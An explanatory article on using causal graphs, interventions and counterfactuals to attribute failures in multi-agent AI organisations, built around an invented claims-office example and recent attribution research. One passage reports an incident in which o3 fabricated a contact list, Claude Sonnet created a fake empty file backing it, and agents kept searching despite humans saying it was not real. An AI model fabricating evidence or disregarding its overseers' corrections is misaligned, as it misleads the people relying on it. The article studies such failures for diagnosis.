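# Causal maps of AI agent organisations: finding which models, tools and people drive an outcome

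## The questions a causal map answers, and a small example

An AI organisation is a group of AI agents in different roles that work with tools and people towards a common goal. An agent here is a language model given a role, usually by a written prompt, and often given access to tools such as a search engine or a database. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organisation, for its experiments, as agents that have different roles, communicate with each other and share a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) also includes a human, who sets the task, clarifies it and authorises any action that needs approval. Explaining a result requires including the people, because an approver's signature can decide a payment just as an agent's message can.

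The insurer Allianz has run such an organisation in Australia since July 2025, for claims over food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, it has seven agents. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. Three more check the customer's cover, the weather on the day and signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent writes up all these decisions for a person, who decides whether to pay.

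Suppose that a chain of this kind pays the wrong amount. The payout agent may have calculated correctly from a wrong input. The audit agent's summary may have left out a doubt that the fraud agent raised, and the person may have signed the summary because nothing in it looked odd. An error can also be harmless if a later component catches it. Because the result depends on how the outputs combine, testing each component separately is not enough to predict how the whole will behave. Shen and colleagues found settings in which an organisation behaved worse than the single model inside it. The trace, the stored record of one run with its messages, tool calls and results in order, is not enough to identify the cause either. It shows the order of events, but one event can follow another without depending on it, and automatic methods for identifying the source of a failure from a trace still have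 low accuracy.

A causal map, or causal graph, shows what depends on what. It is easiest to explain with an example small enough to calculate by hand.

### The claims office

The following claims office is invented, and much simpler than Allianz's. Reader A adds up the customer's receipts and reader B adds up the deductions. A writer combines the two sums into a proposed payment, a checker reviews the proposal, and a human approver makes the final decision. The others are all AI agents. Each node in the table is 1 if something is wrong and 0 if not.

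| Node | What the value 1 means | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reader A returns a wrong sum | Random: 1 with probability 0.1 |
| B | Reader B returns a wrong sum | Random: 1 with probability 0.1 |
| W | The writer's proposal is wrong | W = A or B |
| K | The checker would miss an error | Random: 1 with probability 0.2 |
| H | The human approver would let an error through | H = K |
| Y | The office makes a wrong payment | Y = W and H |

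K describes what the checker would do with an error if there were one, so it has a value even in runs where the proposal is right. The equation H = K means the approver follows the checker. The three random draws are independent, which is an optimistic assumption because the two readers may well run on the same model.

Both readers are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the proposal is wrong with probability 0.19. The checker misses an error with probability 0.2, so the chance of a wrong payment is 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038, or 38 claims in a thousand. Of these 38, reader A alone errs in 18, reader B alone in another 18, and both in the remaining 2. We call one run of this last kind, with A = B = K = 1, "the bad run". In it, both readers erred, the checker missed the error, the approver signed, and the customer received the wrong amount.

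### Graph, equations, intervention and counterfactual

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y directly, with the other variables in the diagram held fixed. The graph of the claims office has five arrows:

A → W ← B, K → H, W → Y ← H

There is no arrow from K to Y because the checker affects the payment only through the approver. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the map includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. If H were left out, there would be an arrow from K to Y. Because the definition uses the word "can", an arrow requires only one setting of the other variables in which the first variable makes a difference to the second. Reader A's sum has an arrow to the proposal because it makes a difference when reader B is right, even though it makes none when reader B is wrong.

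A structural causal model consists of the graph plus an equation for each node, which gives the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and from a random input of its own. Two models can have the same graph but different equations. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire, where either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to start the fire in one model, but both are needed in another because the wood is wet. Likewise, if the writer in the claims office went wrong only when both readers did, the graph would not change, but the chance of a wrong payment would fall from 0.038 to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

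Halpern reads the equals sign in such an equation as an assignment in a computer program. W takes its value from A and B, and forcing W to some value doesn't change A or B. He also prefers to keep chance out of the equations and put everything the modeller has left out into variables set outside the model. Reader A's outside variable would cover both a smudged receipt and the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Because the arrows in the claims office form no loops, the three outside draws fix the value of every node.

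An intervention sets a node to a value from outside and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. It is usually written do(X = x). In the equations, it replaces the line for X with X = x, and in the graph, it removes the arrows that run into X. A randomised drug trial works this way because a coin flip decides who gets the drug, in place of the patient's education, insurance and other usual influences. In the claims office, do(A = 0) means that someone makes sure reader A's sum is right on every claim. The proposal is then wrong only when reader B errs, with probability 0.1, and the chance of a wrong payment falls from 0.038 to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020.

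Setting a value is different from observing it. An investigator who observes H = 1 can infer K = 1, since the approver copies the checker. If a manager instead sets H = 1 by telling the approver to sign everything, the checker stays exactly as reliable as before, but the rate of wrong payments rises to 0.19 because nothing now stops the writer's mistakes from reaching the customer.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past run if one thing had been different. Suppose that reader A had returned the right sum in the bad run. The investigator first works out the values of the three random inputs in that run, which were all 1. She then replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and keeps the inputs at those values. B is still 1, so the proposal is still wrong, and K is still 1, so the approver still signs. The office would have made a wrong payment anyway.

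*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) defines counterfactuals in a way that also works with incomplete evidence. It replaces the original probabilities of the random inputs with their probabilities given what the investigator observed. Suppose the claims office kept no trace and we know only that the payment was wrong. Then the checker must have missed an error by one or both readers. If reader A had been right, the payment would still have been wrong with probability 0.020 / 0.038, or about 0.53.

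With real language models, unlike in the claims office, the random inputs are rarely on record, and the same prompt can produce a different answer on a second try. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) generates counterfactual answers by running the model again on the changed prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole runs. It treats each action as a draw from the model, given the exact prompt, tool descriptions and message history at that point. The method changes one step, lets the agent make all later decisions again, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of outcomes with a confidence interval. Its baseline intervention changes nothing and only redraws the decision at one step, which measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that point. Replay is the general name for rerunning a recorded run from some point with one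 component's output changed.

The answer can depend on whether later random draws are made again or held at their recorded values. If we correct reader A's sum in the bad run, keep reader B's as recorded and let the checker, which acts later, decide again, the probability of a wrong payment is 0.2. If we also hold the checker's draw at its recorded value, a wrong payment is certain. The first result treats the checker's lapse as chance that could have gone differently, while the second treats it as a fact about that run. An investigator can reasonably want either result, but has to state which one a reported number represents.

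### Four questions

Someone who asks which component "mattered" may have any of four questions in mind.

1. Average effect: over many runs, how much does the result change when this component changes?
2. Cause of one result: did this component's output bring about what happened in this run?
3. Division of credit or blame: how large a share of the result belongs to each component?
4. Answerability: who owes an explanation, a repair or compensation?

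In the claims office, these questions have different answers. Reader A matters on average, since wrong payments would fall from 38 to 20 in a thousand if it never erred. In the bad run, an error-free reader A would not have changed the outcome, because reader B's mistake was enough by itself to cause it. But if that clears reader A of blame, the same reasoning must clear reader B, leaving neither with any share of the blame for an error both made. The human approver may still owe the customer an explanation, even though they only repeated the checker's verdict.

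Medicine and policy mostly deal in average effects because nobody can fully observe a treatment's effect on one person, who either had the treatment or did not. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines the average treatment effect as E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰], the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did. Individual effects are easier to study in software because an engineer can run a case again, though random draws limit how closely the second run matches the first.

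The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes type causation, which relates kinds of events, from token causation, which relates particular events. "Droughts cause famines" is a type claim, while a claim that one particular drought caused one particular famine is a token claim. Structural equations are now the most popular way to connect causation with counterfactuals, according to the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, but a model of a single case is not enough to identify the cause in that case. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on causal models, two children, Suzy and Billy, each hold a rock. Suzy throws hers and breaks a window while Billy does nothing. The graph has an arrow from each child to the window because either rock would have broken it, but Billy's arrow does not make his inaction a cause of the damage. Similarly,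 the arrow from reader B to the writer remains on days when only reader A got the sum wrong. Identifying the cause requires a further criterion that uses the values the variables actually took.

Causation in Halpern's framework is all or nothing, so correctly identifying the cause doesn't settle how much blame each party bears. He imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner dead. One has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame in Halpern's sense depends on what a person knew or ought to have known when acting. Likewise, a doctor whose drug kills a patient has caused the death, but may be blameless if the doctor could not have known about the side effect.

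Answerability does not always depend on causation. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin study systems in which an AI model decides the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Sometimes the model decides a case itself and gets it wrong, but the person would have got it wrong too, so asking for help would not have changed the outcome. They still hold the model and the party that designed the hand-over rule responsible, because a trustworthy system should always weigh the benefit of asking. This standard of conduct is open to dispute, but replay could not confirm or refute it.

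Firms also decide who is answerable by assigning responsibility to a role. For the food claims in Australia, an Allianz executive says "ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional", whatever the seven agents contributed to the recommendation. That arrangement needs a person at the end of the process. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Customers there can always reach a human contact, but a causal graph of such a claim would have no node for a human approver, so the firm has to decide on some other basis who answers for a wrong payment.

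## What the nodes and arrows stand for

### Three diagrams that resemble a causal graph

A firm that runs AI agents usually already has diagrams of them. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, a communication graph shows who can message whom, and a trace shows the order of events. Arrows mean something different in each of these diagrams and in a causal graph, even though all four look similar.

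In the claims office, the human approver would sit at the top of the organisation chart, above the checker, but the checker influences the approver, who copies its verdict (H = K). An investigator who started from the chart might spend her time on the approver's judgement, which made no difference to any payment. Reporting lines can still affect a result if the agents know about them. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets up an experiment on this by adding a description of how the agents relate to one another to their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. Who can speak, which messages are visible and how the outputs combine all stay the same. In a causal graph, the description would be a node with arrows into the agents that read it.

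A communication graph has an arrow wherever a message can pass, but the message may not affect what the receiver does. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) proposes a test for agents that exchange a model's internal numerical states instead of text. The receiver gets the real message, no message, a message about a different problem, or one it generated itself. If the receiver does as well with the message about a different problem as with the real one, any benefit from the real message did not come from its content.

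A trace misleads because the order of steps looks like dependence between them. If reader A finishes before reader B on every claim, the trace always shows A and then B, even though neither affects the other. Traces also draw attention to the end of a run, where the failure becomes visible. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a failed web search in which existing methods often attribute the failure to the agent that reported "no results found", when an earlier agent may have written too narrow a query. Assuming that each step depends on everything before it doesn't help, because Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, found that dependencies inferred this way give no information beyond the length of the run.

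### Choosing the nodes

A node has to be a variable, something that can take different values. "Whether reader A returned a wrong sum" is a variable, but "reader A" is not. One agent can therefore supply many nodes, and the right choice depends on what the investigator might want to change.

| One node per | Example from the claims office | What an intervention on it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The sum that reader A sends to the writer | Replace the sum before the writer sees it |
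| Step | Reader A's decision to skip a blurred receipt | Make it read the receipt, then let it continue |
| Agent | Whether reader A gets this claim right | Guarantee its work on the whole claim |
| Underlying model | The language model that reader A runs on | Swap the model for every agent that uses it |
| Tool | What the policy database returns | Supply a different record |
| Person | Whether the approver signs | Instruct the approver |

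Messages and steps are suitable nodes for studying a single run, and agents and models are suitable for averaging over many runs. Some messages need two nodes, one for what the sender meant and wrote, and one for what the receiver took it to mean. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives an example. A buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags of coffee on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates on 3 July. A map with a single node for the order cannot show where the error occurred, because both agents hold identical data.

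Feedback loops also affect the choice. Suppose that the checker in the claims office could send a proposal back to the writer. The proposal would then depend on the checker's comments, which depend on the proposal. With one node per agent the graph would contain a loop, and the random inputs might no longer fix every value. The usual remedy is to unroll the loop by giving each round its own nodes:

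W₁ → C₁ → W₂ → C₂ → H

Here W₁ is the first proposal, C₁ the checker's comments on it, W₂ the revised proposal, and so on. If the writer can still see its first draft, there is also an arrow from W₁ to W₂. All the arrows run forward in time, so no loop remains, and the same equations can apply in every round. The definition of an intervention must now include the rounds it applies to, because correcting the checker's comments in the first round is a different change from correcting them in every round.

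Unrolled graphs get long when agents repeat themselves. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system that gathers repeated steps into a "loop group". CHIEF attributes the failure to the planning agent if that agent kept giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the executing agent if it kept failing even though the planning agent had changed its approach. The grouped graph is easier to read but no longer shows which round mattered.

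### Shared models, prompts and memories

Suppose that both readers in the claims office run on the same language model, which often misreads handwritten figures. On a handwritten claim they will tend to err together, although neither affects the other. The graph needs another node, M, with an arrow to each reader:

A ← M → B

M is 1 if the claim contains something that the shared model tends to misread. M does not record the model's name, because the name is the same on every claim and so cannot explain why the readers err together on only some of them. The name becomes a useful node when the office is considering switching to another model.

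If the map omits M, an analyst who sees the errors coincide may draw an arrow from A to B and wrongly expect that correcting reader A's sum would make reader B more accurate. The omission also makes redundancy look safer than it is. A third reader added to check the other two would often miss the same errors if it ran on the same model, and how much harm this does depends on how often M is 1.

Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions offered few possible answers. Still, a map that gives each model its own node may leave out a common cause of their errors, such as similar training data.

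A mistake in a shared prompt works the same way as a weakness in a shared model. A shared memory is more complicated because the agents also write to it. Its contents at each moment form a node, with arrows from the agents that wrote them and to the agents that read them later. Other common causes lie outside the agents. Ma and colleagues list task difficulty, settings such as time limits, and outside services whose performance varies.

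### Four ways to find the arrows

An agent can declare what it acted on. The writer's proposal, for example, could cite the two messages that contained the sums. Zhao grades the evidence for each dependency by whether the dependency is visible in the trace, declared through added logging, or inferred under some assumption. The reliability of a declared arrow depends on how well the agent knows what influenced it and how willing it is to report it. Language models may fall short on both counts, since the reasoning a model writes out can differ from the strategy it acts on, as Reid and colleagues point out. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because a signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the events happened.

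A language model can also read the trace afterwards and infer the links. This needs no reruns, but it assumes that the trace contains the influence and that the model can recognise it. Models differ a good deal in what they find. When several models drew dependency graphs for the same failed runs in *DCFA* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 68.90 arrows per graph on the hand-crafted part of the data and DeepSeek-R1-32B averaged 46.39. The paper treats both figures as signs of unstable judgement in weaker models. With a gap this large, at least one of the two models must often be wrong, though agreement on the number would not prove that the arrows were right.

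*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) has the language model read the agents' source code instead. The model draws an arrow between two modules if one uses the other's output or decides whether the other runs. Code shows which modules can affect each other, including through paths that no recorded run has taken, so it fits the definition of a causal arrow better than a single trace does. It reveals less about what a language model will do with the text it receives.

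Statistical causal discovery looks for patterns over many runs. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues describes each step by features such as its difficulty and timing, tests which features remain related once it accounts for the context of the run, and then gives the remaining links a direction. The authors prove that it finds the true graph as the data grow without limit, under three assumptions:

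- The causal Markov property: given a node's parents, the nodes that it does not affect carry no further information about it.
- Faithfulness: influences never cancel out exactly. If an office sends its hard claims to a better model, hard and easy claims may show the same error rate, and difficulty will look irrelevant when it is not.
- Contextual sufficiency: the algorithm's summary of the context captures the common causes.

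Real data are far from that limit. One of their two datasets, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, an average of fewer than two per system. Using only failed runs also creates false patterns. In the claims office, the two readers err independently. But among the 38 wrong payments in a thousand claims, reader B erred in all 18 where reader A was right and in only 2 of the 20 where reader A was wrong. An analyst who saw only these failures would conclude that a mistake by one reader makes a mistake by the other less likely.

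Ma and colleagues also reverse every arrow in the flow of data, on the principle that performance dependencies run the opposite way. In their own example, though, an agent that collects data passes on something false and the agent that analyses it fails as a result, so the cause runs the same way as the data. In the claims office, reversing A → W would imply that correcting the writer's proposal changes reader A's sum. Following the arrows backwards is a sensible way to search for the source of a failure, but it doesn't require reversing them.

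The most direct evidence comes from deliberate intervention, in which someone changes one thing and runs the system again. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blocks the messages from one agent to another and keeps everything else the same. The contribution of the channel e on a task x is the fall in the score:

Δ = Q(x, G) − Q(x, G without e)

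Q is the task score and G is the full communication graph. The method then replaces negative values with zero, so a harmful channel looks the same as one that had no effect.

*EDGE* (2026) tests arrows between types of error. It takes runs in which one error came before another, has a language model repair the earlier error, and continues each run with all tool outputs held at their recorded values. A second check discards runs in which the repair failed. If the later error then tends to disappear too, that supports the arrow. Holding the tool outputs fixed prevents unrelated changes, such as updates to a website, from affecting the result. It also hides any influence that passes through the tools, because a corrected search query would have returned different pages.

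An intervention can also fail to reveal an arrow. In the bad run, correcting reader A's sum changes nothing, although the arrow from A to W is real. A tester therefore needs to vary the conditions and repeat each one several times to allow for chance. The type of change also matters. If the writer receives no sum from reader A, it may ask for it again, which tells us little about what it would have done with a wrong sum.

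### How AgentGraph and CHIEF draw their graphs

*AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, describes a platform of the same name that uses a language model to turn traces into graphs. The platform numbers the lines of each trace, removes noise with simple rules and splits long traces into windows that can overlap. The model extracts a small graph from each window, in a format that allows only certain types of node and relation, and a validator checks the types. The platform then merges the small graphs and removes duplicates. It keeps the line numbers throughout, so a user can click on any arrow and see the lines of the trace it came from.

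The nodes are agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and humans. The relation "consumed by" links an input to the agent that uses it, and "produces" links a task to its output. Both follow the flow of data and are good candidates for causal arrows. "Assigned to" records delegation, as an organisation chart does, and "next" records the order of tasks, as a trace does. Anyone who wants a causal graph must first separate these kinds of relation. The line numbers help expose invented arrows, but they can only confirm that a message existed, not that it had an effect.

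Wang and colleagues designed CHIEF to find the source of a failed run. It also relies on a language model, which builds the graph in four stages:

1. It splits the log into consecutive subtasks, using two worked solutions to similar problems as a guide, and checks that the subtasks cover every step without overlapping.
2. Within each subtask, it summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
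3. It draws arrows between subtasks and between agents. To each it attaches patterns that pair a possible mistake upstream with the anomaly that this mistake would cause downstream.
4. It draws arrows between steps by matching the data that one step produced with the data that a later step used.

The prompts limit which arrows the model can draw. Arrows between subtasks can link only consecutive subtasks, and arrows between agents can link only agents within the same subtask. If a planner's mistake in the first subtask causes a problem in the third, only an arrow between steps can link the two directly, and that requires identifiable data to have passed between those steps. If the mistake was forgetting to pass on a requirement, there is no such data, so the model can't draw the arrow. The patterns in the third stage are counterfactual in form, but the model writes them after reading the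 log, and CHIEF does not rerun anything to check them.

### Whether the arrows are right

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a direct test of their arrows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "hallucinated edges" could mislead the diagnosis. Their evidence for the arrows is indirect. The complete system identifies the responsible agent and step better than nearly all its rivals, but on the longer logs, the model named the responsible agent less often with the graph alone (38%) than with the plain log (50%).

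Better diagnosis would not settle the matter, because any tidy arrangement of a long log may make it easier to read. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that structured logs beat raw transcripts and that graphs beat structured logs. Zhao ran a stricter comparison, using dependencies recovered from six collections of runs to predict which runs would fail. The real graphs were compared with rewired ones, in which each step kept the same number of dependencies but was linked to different steps. Within a single collection, a test planned in advance could not distinguish the real graphs from the rewired ones. Any predictive value the graphs had there may have come from the number of arrows at each step rather than from where the arrows led.

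*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) scores the graphs themselves, which is an advance on scoring the diagnosis alone. It provides a set of traces with agreed graphs of how errors led to failures, checks those graphs against expert-curated ones, and reports that its own method reproduces the agreed graphs better than strong alternatives. However, this score measures agreement with other readers of the same traces. Reruns like those in *EDGE* come closer to testing whether one error produces another.

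### Missing arrows and other firms' agents

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, but a link can be missing from a log only because nobody recorded it.

Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file in the shared file system. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A graph of messages alone would miss part of how the belief spread, because after o3's request, agents could pick it up from the file without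 any further message. The file needs its own node, with an arrow from Sonnet and arrows to the agents that came across it.

In ordinary firms too, agents may usually affect each other through shared files. Reid and colleagues report, from conversations with industry in mid-2026, that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents working for different people can interact through shared documents, calendars and code. In a market, agents can affect each other through public prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit channel between them, but each could react to the other's prices.

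The problem is harder when the agents belong to different firms, because each firm's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm can be wrong about which of these it is in. If a customer of the claims office uses their own agent to file a claim, the office's system now includes a component that the office cannot inspect or control.

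The office can still draw a node for the claim as it arrived, with an arrow to each reader, and treat everything before that as an outside variable. This works as long as the customer's agent affects the office only through the claim. It fails if that agent runs on the same model as the readers, because one weakness could then both put an error into the claim and stop the readers from noticing it. The office would not normally know this, since firms cannot see which models their counterparties use unless an agreement requires disclosure. For firms that accept common rules, Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents and a joint log that reveals tampering. Without such records, the map has to stop at the claim form, and the office cannot tell whether a false figure came from the customer or the customer's agent.

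## When a group of agents can be treated as one

A customer who files a claim could draw the whole claims office as one node, with receipts going in and a payment coming out. Inside the office, a manager might draw the two readers as one "reading team" to keep the map small. Merging nodes discards detail, but a precise test can check whether the smaller map still gives the right answers. It is harder to determine whether the merged group is also an agent with its own goal.

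### Merging the two readers

A causal abstraction is a coarse causal model that agrees with a more detailed one. To check that they agree, we can intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify first and make the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful if both routes give the same answer for every intervention it covers. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) credits the formal idea to papers by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017 and by Beckers and Halpern in 2019.

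Suppose we replace readers A and B with a single node R. We could let R be 1 if either reader is wrong, or only if both are.

| Intervention on the readers | Proposal W in the detailed model | R, if it means "either is wrong" | R, if it means "both are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With "either is wrong", W always equals R, so the merger is faithful. With "both are wrong", the proposal can be right or wrong when R = 0. An analyst who had only past records could miss this problem. In a thousand claims, at least one reader is right in 990, and the proposal is wrong in 180 of those. A coarse model that gave W an error rate of 180/990, or about 0.18, whenever R = 0 would fit the records perfectly. But if someone then corrected both readers, the true error rate would fall to zero while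 the model still predicted 0.18.

Even the faithful merger can't fully express a correction to one reader. Correcting only reader A does not set R to 0 or 1, because reader B may still err, so the coarse model can represent the correction only as a fall in R's error rate from 0.19 to 0.1. In the bad run, correcting the whole reading team would have prevented the wrong payment, but correcting either reader alone would not. These are different changes, which is why their effects can differ and why merging nodes can alter the scores that divide credit and blame.

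### Causal games

The reading team is a valid node, but the model doesn't give it a goal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds goals to causal graphs. Its causal games have three types of node. A chance node is an ordinary variable. A decision node has no equation until an agent chooses a rule for it, and the arrows into it show what the agent can see when deciding. A utility node records how well an agent does.

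In one of their examples, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system is given the worker's education but not their temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker.

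The worker's best plan depends on the hiring rule. If the firm hires everyone, going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 or 2. If it hires only graduates, going to university gives the worker a payoff of 4 or 3 instead of 0. An ordinary causal graph doesn't show this dependence, because the worker's choice is affected by the rule behind the hiring decision and not by the decision itself, which comes later.

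Hammond and colleagues give each node an extra parent, called a mechanism node, which determines how the node depends on its other parents. A decision's mechanism node is the agent's decision rule, or policy. In a model of a firm hiring a worker, an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's rule means that the worker would choose a different rule if the firm's rule changed. The firm's best rule also depends on the worker's, so arrows between mechanism nodes can form a loop even when arrows between events do not. The loop may have several solutions, each an equilibrium in which neither side could do better by changing only its own rule.

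Mechanism nodes distinguish a change to a single run from a lasting change to the system. If an engineer changes one message in a recorded run, every agent's rule stays the same, but if a firm permanently rewrites the checker's prompt and the other agents know about it, they may change their rules in response. Replaying one run can therefore give a poor forecast of a lasting change's effects. Researchers have built definitions of blame and intention on related models.

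### A test for agents

To build a causal game, the modeller must already know which nodes are decisions and which agent makes each one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to find out. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

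In the main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left instead.

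The procedure finds the arrows by changing one variable and recording whether a second responds while all the others are held fixed. Two more checks then identify the goal. First, the agent's rule must still respond to changes in an outcome after the experimenter has cut that outcome off from everything downstream, which distinguishes a goal from a mere means. Second, the response must disappear when the agent's decision no longer has any effects, since the agent then has no reason to adapt. The cheese passes both checks, but the mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is once its position has no bearing on the cheese.

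If we apply this test to the claims office, we find no agents, even though the office includes four language models and a person. Each equation stays the same when the others change, and the approver copies the checker however unreliable the checker becomes. A real approver who learned that the checker missed most errors would probably start reading the proposals, and would then pass the test.

Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the policy is frozen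 after training. A language model's weights are usually frozen during use as well, but we can tell it in a prompt that the consequences of its actions have changed. We need to test whether each model then adapts.

Mechanism nodes can also show an influence that the ordinary graph leaves out. An earlier paper proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers commonly build such user models from past clicks, so a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. By their test, the system still influences its users in a goal-directed way.

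The procedure has two limits that matter for groups. Its labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out an agent's true goal, the procedure may label a means to that goal as the goal. It also wrongly identifies a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent, an error the authors hope to fix. Since the agents in an AI organisation share a goal by definition, we can't use the procedure to determine whether such a group acts as one agent.

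### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(actual reward − predicted reward)², so it does best when its predictions are accurate. The system as a whole seems to pursue the actual reward, even though neither part is maximising it.

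A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is wrong in practice. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, the critic and the actor. The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions affect the state, and the actor's rule responds indirectly, by changing when the critic's does. Kenton and colleagues also state that a coarser diagram, with one agent that pursues the reward, is accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues noticed that this claim came without an argument, and they supply a proof.

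Their version has two actions and two states. For each action, an accurate critic predicts

P(state 0 | action) × P(reward | state 0) + P(state 1 | action) × P(reward | state 1)

and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. A single agent that wanted the reward itself would compare exactly the same two sums. Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7, and that the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The two sums are 0.26 and 0.66, so both models choose action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the sums become 0.74 and 0.34, and both models switch to action 0. They agree in the same way for all other probabilities, so the coarse model is faithful. In that model, the system is one agent whose goal is the reward, and its incentive to influence the state is visible.

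The coarse model has no node for the critic, so the proof doesn't cover interventions on it. If someone tampered with the critic's predictions, the actor would follow the false ones, and a model of a single reward-seeking agent would no longer predict the actor's choices. An investigator who suspects that the critic is at fault needs the detailed map.

### A formal account of collective agency

Jørgensen and colleagues generalise from this case. In their view, a group is a collective agent when treating its joint action as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The formal account has four steps:

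1. Choose a goal, written as a utility function, and a standard of rationality, which says which policies are acceptable in each situation. The usual standard is best response: the policy must maximise expected utility, given everyone else's policies.
2. A decision-maker is an agent, relative to that goal and standard, if its policy is acceptable in every situation.
3. Exclude empty cases. Any behaviour at all maximises a utility that never changes, so a "non-trivial" agent must also behave differently in at least two situations.
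4. Build a coarse model in which one node stands for the group, and check that the model is faithful. The group is a collective agent if its node passes steps 2 and 3.

For the last step, the modeller needs a function τ that translates the values of the detailed variables V into values of the coarse variables V*, and a function ω that translates interventions. The coarse model is faithful if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

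P(τ(V)) after do(i) in the detailed model = P(V*) after do(ω(i)) in the coarse model

The interventions here act on mechanism nodes, so the agents can adapt to them. If there are several equilibria, the two models must match on all of them.

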